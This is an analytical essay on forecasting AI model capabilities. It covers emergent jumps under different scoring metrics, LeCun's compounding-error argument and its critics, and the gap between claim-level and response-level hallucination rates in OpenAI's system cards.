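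This is good evidence that some jumps do not come from the scoring rule. But MMLU and C-Eval ask for a single choice, so errors do not compound across a long answer. On GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps of reasoning, the researchers reported only exact match, so compounding errors could still explain part of the threshold.

Du and colleagues also question the 2023 finding that the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smaller models had mostly become less overconfident.

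*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the 2023 paper, found a related problem in five model families tested on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured the correlation between models' scores and the amount of computation used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. That share fell to about 40% when the score compared the correct answer only with the other listed options. Using the Brier score did not restore the relationship, and using accuracy weakened it further.

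A model can give the correct option a higher probability and still get the question wrong, because the probabilities of wrong options can rise too. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4% among all possible continuations, but raises that of a wrong option from 1% to 6%. The larger model now chooses the wrong option, although the smaller one chose correctly. A forecast of accuracy must therefore include the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

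Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition often fall into two groups, one that handles longer problems well and one that handles them badly. Models of the same size can fall into either group by chance, so a researcher who trains one model at each size may see a jump or a smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Leonardo Berti, Flavio Giorgi and Gjergji Kasneci, adds that the probability of falling into the successful group rises gradually with size. In a related experiment on MMLU, the separate groups were still visible under a score based on per-token loss.

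The survey also describes an experiment closer to hallucination, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and tested how well models learned the facts in them. Learning began abruptly as the models grew or as the share of biographies increased, even when the researchers measured it by loss. So the share of false claims, *p*, may not fall steadily for facts that are rare in the training text.

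By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in the survey, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. But pooling many different models can hide jumps, because the average rises gradually when model families improve suddenly at different sizes.

### Whether edit distance predicts exact match

A smooth score would be useful if it predicted the all-or-nothing score, even if nobody cared about the smooth score itself. Wei agreed that such a score would be very significant, but had seen no substantial evidence of one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 analysis does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

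The average edit distance does not determine the exact-match score. Suppose a model's four-digit answers contain one wrong digit on average. If every answer has exactly one wrong digit, the exact-match score is 0%. If digit errors are independent and equally likely in each position, it is 32%. If a quarter of the answers are wrong in all four digits and the rest are perfect, it is 75%.

Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic skill. Their example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The table compares three wrong answers, and the second is theirs.

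| Model's answer | Edit distance in digits | Numerical error | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9714 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2724 | 1 | 7,000 | 0 |
| 9699 | 3 | 25 | 0 |

The answer 2724 scores better than 9699 on edit distance but worse on numerical error, which supports Wei's complaint that partial credit is arbitrary. For predicting exact match, however, the number of wrong digits is more relevant, because an answer matches only when that number is zero. Wei's criticism applies more strongly when edit distance is used as evidence that a model understands addition.

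In their survey, Berti and colleagues make three further criticisms of the 2023 analysis. One is that graphs showing accuracy on a logarithmic scale can make a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look smooth. But the compounding formula also predicts a steep rise in accuracy, so the graphs do not contradict it. Berti and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the 2023 analysis describes its model as matching the data "qualitatively" and gives no statistical test of the fit.

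Their last criticism concerns the BIG-Bench formula for detecting emergence. They say that Schaeffer and colleagues counted only scores above 100 as emergent, and they suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. They give the example of four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which have an emergence score of only 8.5. The example shows that the formula can miss an obvious jump, but lowering the cutoff to 20 would not catch this one either.

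In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) compared edit distance with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. Exact-match scores jumped as models grew, while edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and did not separate easy questions from hard ones. A second smooth score, based on similarity of meaning, separated them better but was no more useful for predicting exact match.

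Edit distance could mislead on this task. If a model copies the scrambled word "plaent" unchanged, its answer differs from "planet" by only two letters, even though it has unscrambled nothing. Wei and colleagues left word unscrambling out of their comparison of metrics because they considered exact match the only sensible score for it. The result is also preliminary and covers one task, so it does not show that edit distance fails for arithmetic.

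Wu and Lo had more success with multiple-choice questions. They scored 56 models with a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability given to all listed options. The relationship between this score and accuracy was almost linear, and they could estimate it from models too small to show the jump.

They also found that average performance can stay flat because opposite trends on hard and easy questions roughly cancel out. As models grew, they first got worse at hard questions and later better, a U-shaped pattern. On easy questions, they improved, got worse and then improved again. One hard question was about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, against 29% for the option that would be right without the word "doesn't".

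Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, then averaged the curves to forecast how larger models would perform. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve did not. But they located the start of the jump by hand, and some forecasts failed when they changed the type of curve. A smooth score can therefore sometimes predict accuracy, but the result depends on choices that a forecaster would have to make before seeing the jump.

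To answer Wei's objection, Schaeffer and colleagues would need to use the smaller GPT-3 models to forecast the exact-match score of the largest one. They did not do this, though they could reply that they never presented their mathematical model as exact.

### Predicting task scores from training loss

Later researchers have tried to make such forecasts, often from loss instead of edit distance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance worsened, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped.

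The trend could also depend on details of the test. In one study, performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as loss improved, but it followed a clean curve in another study that changed the number of answer options and other settings. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues looked for only one simple family of curves, so some of the remaining 28 tasks may be predictable in another way. Even so, their result shows that a smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in any given task score.

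Forecasts are more reliable under narrower conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular results but do not eliminate them. It also reports that loss corresponds closely to ability across model sizes and designs if the training data stay the same. A company cannot rely on that relationship when comparing versions of a model trained on different data.

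Part of the difficulty is that an average loss combines many kinds of token. This matters for factual answers because some of those tokens affect only phrasing. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes methods that use an S-shaped curve to predict performance on every task from this average, and instead trains a neural network to predict performance from the losses on individual tokens.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) answers Wei's question most directly. It predicts the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, which is an all-or-nothing score for written solutions. It compares forecasts based on training computation, on model size and amount of training data, and on the probability the model gives to a reference solution. All three were about equally accurate, but the forecasts based on reference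 solutions had the most stable estimates, across nearly five orders of magnitude of computation. The researchers do not know why this method works so well, given that the reference may be only one of a vast number of valid solutions.

These results and the programming forecast by Hu and colleagues show that a smooth score can predict an all-or-nothing score on some tasks. Researchers have to estimate and test the relationship for each task, and a smooth curve alone is not evidence that it exists.

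### Legal briefs and reading lists

For factual answers, the choice between *R* and *p* depends on how someone will use the answer. If a model writes legal briefs with 50 citations each, and the share of false citations falls from 10% to 8%, *R* falls only from 99.5% to 98.5%, as in the earlier example of 50 claims. A lawyer who files the briefs unchecked gains almost nothing, because one invented case may discredit the whole document.

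Now suppose the same model recommends 50 books, and the same share of them do not exist. The improvement raises the average number of real books from 45 to 46. Each real book is useful even if others on the list do not exist, so *p* describes the benefit to the reader better than *R* does.

The type of document does not settle the matter by itself. If the lawyer checks every citation before filing, the work of replacing false ones depends mainly on their number, which falls by a fifth. A simple way to combine both kinds of harm is

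expected cost = a × np + b × R

where *a* is the cost of each false claim and *b* is the extra cost of an answer that contains any false claim at all. For the reading list, *b* is close to zero. For the unchecked brief, it is much larger than *a*. In the example, *np* falls from 5 to 4 while *R* barely moves, so the improvement is worth about *a* plus one hundredth of *b*.

A tester who checks every claim in a set of answers can work out both *p* and *R* from the same judgments. Reporting both, along with the number of claims per answer, lets lawyers and readers decide how much the errors matter for their own purposes.

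## Yann LeCun's argument that long answers must go wrong

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a model that writes one token at a time will go wrong if it writes for long enough. This well-known argument against language models relies on the formula for the probability that an answer is fully correct, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain why models can seem to improve suddenly. LeCun uses it to predict a limit that no amount of training can remove.

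### The argument and its history

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument in March 2023 in his opening statement at a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A later version of the slides, from LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), shows a tree of correct answers inside a larger tree of all possible token sequences. Each token has a probability *e* of taking the model out of the tree of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

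P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun adds on the slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a Twitter post reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can make *e* smaller but says that it cannot eliminate the problem. He says a solution would need models that stay fluent without generating text token by token.

The argument depends on errors being permanent, and one supporter offered a reason why they might be. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this supporter's example of a model that analyzes a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen was captured. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has had few examples of how to recover from one. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its later analysis moves further from the real game.

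The formula implies a half-life, the number of tokens after which half of all answers have gone wrong:

half-life ≈ 0.69/e

The half-life is about 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, at an error rate of 1%, and about 700 tokens at 0.1%. Under this formula, a model must cut its error rate to a tenth to write ten times as much with the same chance of success.

For any *e* above zero, the chance of a correct answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer, but nobody needs answers of unlimited length. A model could write 500 tokens correctly 90% of the time if *e* were about 0.02%, or one error in roughly 4,700 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suggests that the leading developers have used more data and computing power to lower *e* until the usable length, about 1/*e* tokens, exceeds what most users need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022, people had to supervise nearly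 every step of a model's work, but by 2026 models routinely carried out tasks with many steps.

LeCun has since stated the assumptions more openly. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". By September 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun listed three limits of language models, and compounding token errors was not among them. But Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still sees the models as essentially a dead end.

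### Whether writing token by token is the cause

LeCun's preferred alternative is an energy-based model, which assigns a single number to a whole answer, low for a good answer and high for a bad one. The system searches for an answer with a low number. Because the number applies to the whole answer, the system does not have to fix each token before choosing the next.

However, *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a 2026 conference paper, proves an exact correspondence between autoregressive and energy-based models. The proof starts from the chain rule of probability, which turns any distribution over whole texts into a product of next-token probabilities. A distribution that gives probability only to correct answers can therefore be written token by token, with *e* equal to zero. Training may never find such a model, but the obstacle would then be what the model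 can learn and compute, not the fact that it writes one token at a time.

Kalai and colleagues' analysis of hallucination supports the same conclusion, because it does not rely on next-word prediction. A model without reliable information about a person's birthday can invent one whether it writes the date token by token or all at once.

### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions three assumptions behind it: that *e* is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from an error.

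If *e* changes along the answer, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of avoiding an error at each token. Suppose *e* is 1% for the first 100 tokens and halves with every further 100, perhaps because the earlier text makes the later text easier to predict. The chance of a correct answer then levels off at about 13%, whereas a constant 1% would leave a chance of only 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. The chance levels off above zero only if *e* falls quickly enough. If *e* falls but settles above zero, the chance still goes to zero. If *e* rises with length, the chance falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

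When errors are not independent, more answers can also be correct than the constant-rate formula predicts. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the questions and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. The average error rate is 1% per token, so the formula predicts that 0.7% of 500-token answers will be correct. But about 50% will be correct, because all the errors fall in answers to the second half of the questions.

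The chess example involves a different kind of dependence, in which one error causes more. This adds errors to answers that already contain one, but it does not make error-free answers rarer if the chance of a first error stays the same.

### A model that can return to the correct path

Dropping the third assumption changes the result most. Suppose that text is always in one of two states, on the correct path or off it. At each token, text on the path leaves it with probability *e*, and text off the path returns with probability *q*. If *s* is the chance of being on the path now, the chance after the next token is

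s(1 − e) + (1 − s)q

The first term covers text that stays on the path, and the second covers text that returns. In the long run departures and returns balance, and the chance settles at

q/(e + q)

With *e* at 1% and *q* at 4%, the text stays on the path for an average of 100 tokens at a time and off it for an average of 25, so 80% of its tokens are on the path. The table compares the chance that the text is on the path at a given token with the chance that it has never left the path by that token.

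| Tokens written | On the correct path now | Never left the correct path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 81.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 80.0% | 0.7% |

The last column is LeCun's formula, which recovery does not affect. Recovery changes only the probability that the text is on the path at a given point. Even a small chance of returning keeps that probability from falling to zero. If *q* were 0.1%, a tenth of *e*, about 9% of the text would still be on the path in the long run.

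Models do sometimes recover from errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun*, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance that its answer is wrong therefore rises and then falls, which cannot happen if every error is permanent. LeCun's supporter had already argued that models would need an enormous collection of their own mistakes with corrections, which nobody was likely to assemble. But developers can train a model on its own attempts where a computer can check the result. LeCun explains in the conversation with Manyika that a system can run programs, check mathematical proofs and learn from the outcome.

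LeCun remains unimpressed by written reasoning. In an interview for anneliesgamble's *AI for the Real World*, he called it a very inefficient way to make language models approach reasoning. This objection to its efficiency and quality is compatible with models recovering from some errors.

### Key tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the assumption of a constant error rate. They divide an answer's *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, such as those that state facts, express logical relations or change the subject, and *n* − *k* others, which the surrounding text largely determines. The chance of a correct answer becomes

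P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e_key* is the error rate on key tokens and *e_non* is the much lower rate on the rest. They argue that *e_non* approaches zero as context accumulates, and that *k* grows more slowly than *n* because even a book-length argument turns on a limited number of decisions.

Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does little by itself to change the chance that an answer is correct. Suppose 45 of 500 tokens are key, with an error rate of 2%, and the others are always right. The chance of a correct answer is then 40%, compared with 41% if the same expected number of errors is spread evenly over all 500 tokens. The number of key tokens that a longer answer adds does matter, as the next table shows for the same error rate.

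| Growth of *k* | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 2.6% | 0.00005% |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| No growth after 500 tokens | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues draw their evidence from other researchers' work. One study found that about 9% of tokens in natural text become much easier to predict with a long context than with a short one. The lower a model's prediction error on those tokens, the better it tended to perform on other tasks (a correlation of about −0.96), while its error on the remaining 91% had almost no relation to performance. In another study, about 1,000 tokens out of 100,000 received 96% of the attention in a Llama-3 model, a measure of which earlier tokens the model draws on. In a third, compressing the context by 99% reduced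 accuracy by less than 1.5%.

These results support the idea that some tokens matter much more than others, but not the idea that *k* grows slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable". If that share stays at 9%, *k* grows in proportion to length, and the chance of success still falls exponentially, as in the first row of the table. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

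The 9% figure is also a poor guide to the risk of factual errors. It counts tokens that depend on distant text, but a person's birth year may depend only on the name earlier in the same sentence. A longer biography usually contains more names and dates, so it has more places where it can state something false. Slow growth in the number of such places is more plausible for a long proof that keeps using the same few definitions.

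### How errors spread between tokens

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026), Majumdar drops the assumption of independence and examines how strongly the tokens of an answer depend on one another. The paper's dependency kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of positions. Each entry measures how much information the token at one position gives about the token at the other once the prompt and all the remaining tokens are known. In code, most of the large entries are for nearby positions, because brackets must match and variable types must agree. In a poem, a word near the start can constrain one near the end.

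Majumdar counts an output as acceptable if it stays within some tolerance of a reference answer. Small deviations use up that tolerance and make later failures more likely. For an output of *L* tokens, the result is

P(acceptable) ≤ γ(L) × exp(−εL)

where ε is the minimum chance at each step of a token that breaks the tolerance on its own. The second factor is close to LeCun's formula. The first, γ(*L*), lies between 0 and 1 and represents the additional harm from earlier deviations. Majumdar proves that this factor must shrink exponentially with length if dependencies are dense, and that it shrinks at most exponentially if they are local.

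The two bounds allow exponential decay in both cases. Majumdar also notes that no task can decay faster than exponentially, so the guarantee for code is useful only if its constant is small. The illustration with real data covers stretches of only 32 tokens from five public benchmarks and measures dependencies between tokens, not errors. The theory also keeps LeCun's third assumption, that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

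Majumdar shows that a perfect outside checker, which inspects the text from time to time and corrects deviations, can only reduce the additional harm. Such a checker is more realistic for code, where many mistakes are visible from nearby lines, than for a poem, whose quality depends on lines the model has not yet written.

### A proposed test

Miranda's May 2026 post proposes a test using data from models that work with a checker such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The test would measure success at different output lengths to decide between three explanations: LeCun's formula, the two-state model with recovery, and a success rate that doesn't change with length. In June, Miranda called LeCun's formula "a motivation, not a theorem". Neither the May post nor the June follow-up reports results.

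The predictions differ enough for such a test to be informative. If a system succeeds on 90% of proofs with 100 steps, LeCun's formula predicts 81% at 200 steps and 35% at 1,000. If the system can recover from errors, its success rate should level off. But a mixture of easy and hard problems also produces a curve that levels off, as the example with two kinds of question showed, so the curve alone would not prove recovery. Longer proofs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to length. The test would be more convincing if it also measured how often the system made an error and then repaired it.

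Theoretical work on checkers gives some reason to expect that models can recover from errors. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a language model that keeps revising a program until a checker accepts it. If each revision has a fixed chance δ of making progress, the process is certain to finish and takes at most 4/δ revisions on average, which is 40 when δ is 10%. This result requires a reliable checker. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2026) finds that when the checker is itself a trained model, its small mistakes can grow into severe failures as the text gets longer, and that letting the system undo earlier steps makes it provably more robust.

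### Corrected drafts and printed errors

Much of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "correct answer". Suppose someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and a model replies, "Charles Dickens. No, that's wrong. It was George Eliot." A tester who grades only the final answer will give full credit. By this standard, the reply never left LeCun's tree of correct answers, because a correct ending was still possible after "Dickens". A tester who requires every statement to be true will mark the reply wrong because of its first two words, whatever the model writes afterwards.

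Gwern's objection concerns the final answer. Mathematics problems usually have one, and the working matters only as a way to reach it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) still uses LeCun's formula as a baseline, with reasoning steps in place of tokens, but on the stated condition that the final answer is right only if every step is right. A model that corrects its own working can reach the right answer after a wrong step, so it does not meet that condition.

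Every claim in a biography or a legal summary is part of the final answer. If a model gives a false date in the second paragraph and then writes ten accurate paragraphs, it has returned to the correct path, but the false date is still there. In the two-state example, the text is off the path for about 20% of its length, which resembles *p*, while 99.3% of 500-token answers leave the path at least once, which resembles *R*. Recovery keeps *p* from rising towards 100% as the text gets longer, but *R* still approaches 100%.

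Recovery lowers *R* only if the model removes the false claim before the reader sees it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they compose an answer, so they can correct some errors before they reach the reader. A system can also draft the answer, check each claim against sources and rewrite the false ones. In the earlier example of 50 independent claims, *p* is 10% and *R* is 99.5%. If the system treats that answer as a draft and replaces 80% of the false claims with true ones, *p* falls to 2% and *R* to 63.6%. To bring *R* below 10%, it must replace about 98% of them.

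Another method is to write many drafts and keep the best. LeCun describes this as a search that makes the system "no longer pure LLMs". At the same error rate, only about one draft in 200 has no false claims, but 100 independent drafts have a 40% chance of including at least one. The system must still recognize that draft, and the drafts may not be independent. Arbuzov and colleagues note that comparing several attempts works well for slips in reasoning, which differ from one attempt to the next, but not for missing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can get it wrong in all 100 drafts.

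## OpenAI's factuality figures: false claims and answers containing one

Comparing the formula for *R* with real answers requires claim-level and response-level error rates for the same answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of GPT-5, gives both rates for four models. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web.

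The two new models were gpt-5-main, a fast model that replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3 and reasons at length before it answers. If errors were independent and OpenAI had counted every false claim, the formula would predict three to six times as many flawed answers as OpenAI reported.

### How OpenAI extracted and graded the claims

A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and marked errors as minor or major. The claim-level rate counts every false claim, minor or major. The response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major false claim. Three minor errors in an answer therefore raise the claim-level rate but not the response-level rate.

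OpenAI does not define "major" in the card. A wrong drug dose would presumably count and a wrong middle initial would not, but many errors fall between the two, and the grading model had to classify each one.

OpenAI also had people judge the extracted claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as false, so if the checked claims were a random sample, its extra catches could explain only about half of the 25% disagreement. Either the sample contained unusually many doubtful claims, or people rejected many claims that the grader accepted. The check covered only whether claims were true, so it doesn't show whether the grader could reliably tell major errors from minor ones.

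OpenAI describes a more detailed procedure for two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact questions call for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore prompts call for biographies. The model o3 first listed every relevant claim in an answer. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. OpenAI reports only claim-level rates for these tests, so the results can't be used to check the formula.

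Progress looked much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. The hallucination rate fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking. When an answer makes a single claim, *p* and *R* are the same, so compounding does not explain the small fall.

### What independence predicts

OpenAI gives the average number of correct claims per answer instead of the total. If *c* is the number of correct claims, the total is approximately

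n = c/(1 − p)

For o3, this is 7.7/0.873, or about 8.8 claims per answer, of which about 1.1 are false. The formula then gives *R* = 1 − 0.873⁸·⁸, or about 70%. The table compares such predictions with the rates OpenAI measured.

| Model | False claims (*p*) | Correct claims per answer | Estimated claims per answer (*n*) | Predicted answers with any false claim | Measured answers with a major false claim |
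|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |

Part of the gap may come from using an average for *n*. Some ChatGPT answers, such as poems, may contain no factual claims. Suppose that half of o3's answers made no claims and the other half made twice the average number. The formula would then predict that 45% of answers contain a false claim, instead of 70%. But for the prediction to fall to 22%, about 22% of the answers would have to contain all the claims, with about 40 in each. Variation in the number of claims is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

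### Severity and clustering

The response-level rate leaves out minor errors, which lowers it directly. If a share *m* of false claims is major and errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one major false claim is

R_major = 1 − (1 − mp)ⁿ

This formula matches the measured rates if about 23% of GPT-4o's false claims were major, 22% of o3's, 19% of gpt-5-main's and 14% of gpt-5-thinking's. These shares are plausible, but OpenAI does not publish the actual shares.

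The other explanation is that false claims tend to occur together, so the same number of them affects fewer answers. In 100 answers, o3 made about 112 false claims. If all of them were major, they must have been in just 22 answers, about five in each.

For gpt-5-thinking, clustering alone is a much less plausible explanation. Its 100 answers contained about 34 false claims, which would all have to fall in about five answers, about seven in each. The average answer made only 7.5 claims, so almost every claim in those five would have to be false unless they were much longer than the rest. Many of the false claims were therefore probably minor.

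The published figures do not show how much each explanation contributes. For example, o3's 112 false claims could include 22 major ones, each in a different answer, or 66 major ones, with three in each of 22 answers. Both cases give a claim-level rate of 12.7% and a response-level rate of 22.0%. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of false claims that were major. Publishing the share of answers with any false claim would also allow a direct comparison with the 70% that independence predicts.

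Grading by severity can also take a test out of saturation. In the earlier example of 50 independent claims, cutting *p* from 10% to 8% barely changes *R*. If a fifth of the false claims are major and the tester counts only those, the same improvement lowers the response-level rate from 63.6% to 55.4%. The result then depends heavily on which errors the grader considers major. If o3's errors were independent and a stricter grader called twice as many of them major, its measured rate would rise from 22% to about 40% without any change in its answers.

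### Why whole answers improved more than claims

In both of OpenAI's model comparisons, the response-level rate, which counts an answer as wrong if it contains even one major error, fell more than the claim-level rate. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the response-level rate fell by 78% and the claim-level rate by 65%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the response-level rate fell by 44% and the claim-level rate by 26%.

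The basic formula predicts a smaller fall in *R* for o3's successor, from 70% to 29%, a relative drop of 58%. But the formula counts every false claim, while the measured rates count only major ones. Saturation has little effect on the measured rates because even o3 had no major false claim in 78% of its answers.

The new models made fewer claims per answer, which explains some of the difference. A smaller share of those claims was also false, so the number of false claims per answer fell by 70% between o3 and gpt-5-thinking and by 38% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. Each fall is larger than the corresponding fall in *p* but smaller than the fall in the response-level rate.

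The remaining difference could mean that OpenAI reduced major errors more than minor ones. If errors were independent, major false claims fell by 77%, from 2.8% of o3's claims to 0.65% of gpt-5-thinking's, while minor ones fell by 61%. Alternatively, major errors may have stayed at 22% of false claims but become more clustered, so that the average answer with a major false claim contained about 1.5 of them instead of 1.1. Someone who discards an answer after finding one major error would benefit equally in both cases, but someone who corrects each one would benefit more in the first.

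### The GPT-5.2 figures

OpenAI kept both definitions in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December of that year. The claim-level rate still counted any factual error, and the response-level rate still required a major one. Marina Lyubimova, in an article for the website AIgazine, gives these figures from the card:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim |
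|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the launch announcement, supports the response-level figures. With search enabled, 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers and 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's were "without errors", so 8.8% and 6.1% had errors. The 8.8% matches Lyubimova's figure. The 6.1% is 0.3 points higher than Lyubimova's, perhaps because OpenAI ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort for the announcement. The match suggests that "without errors" means without major errors, so some of the 93.9% may contain minor ones.

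Lyubimova's article is the only source for the claim-level figures. They are consistent with OpenAI's statement in the card that GPT-5.2 Thinking, when it could browse, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and finance.

GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate was 4.5% in the August card and 1.1% in December, but its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI notes that results for older models may vary slightly because it tests their latest versions, but these differences are too large for that to explain. The prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims probably changed.

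One possibility is that the grader now counts claims differently. If 7.3% of answers contain a major false claim, there are at least 7.3 false claims per 100 answers. At the August average of 7.5 claims per answer, a claim-level rate of 1.1% gives only about 8.3 false claims per 100 answers, so nearly nine in ten would have to be major. If the new grader found 40 claims in an average answer, only about one in six would have to be major. OpenAI says in its announcement that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. Whatever the cause, comparing August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% would greatly exaggerate the progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

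Within the December test, the claim-level and response-level rates should fall almost in proportion, because few answers contain even one major false claim. This assumes that answer length, the share of false claims that are major, and how much false claims cluster in the same answers all stay about the same. From GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the claim-level rate fell by 27% and the response-level rate by 21%, and rounding in the published figures could explain the difference. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates fell by 47% and 34%, too large a difference for rounding to explain. Saturation can't explain it at such low rates, but longer answers or a larger share of major errors could.

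OpenAI described this result in two ways on the same day. In the card, it said the new model performed as well as earlier ones or slightly better. In the announcement, it said responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. A fall from 8.8% to about 6% in the share of answers with errors fits both descriptions, because it is less than three percentage points but almost a third of the original rate. The improvement depended on search, since without it that share fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%.

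Press coverage can make such figures harder to compare. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) quotes a Mashable report that put "hallucinations" at 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The 12.7% equals OpenAI's response-level rate without browsing, so all three are probably rates for whole answers without browsing. The 4.5% in the August card is the rate for single claims with browsing, so the difference between it and the 10.9% does not show that hallucinations more than doubled.

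### From typical conversations to flagged errors

For later models, OpenAI often published relative improvements without the underlying rates, as with the falls given earlier for GPT-5.4 (33% in false claims and 18% in responses with any error). If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 made the same number of claims per answer and errors were independent, these falls would imply that GPT-5.2 averaged about one and a half false claims per answer and that *R* fell from about 79% to 65%. These rates are much higher than those in the December card, which would be expected if the test counted minor errors or used harder prompts. But if GPT-5.4's answers were longer, much lower rates could produce the same falls.

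Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that catalogues public claims and their sources, lists only claim-level improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant over GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged a factual error.

Flagged conversations then became the basis of the hallucination test in OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, already has a section on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports the share of answers with any error and how often the model repeats the particular error that a user flagged. It gives no claim-level rate for this test and no longer separates major errors from minor ones. The heading for flagged conversations is the only one under hallucinations in two OpenAI documents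 from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

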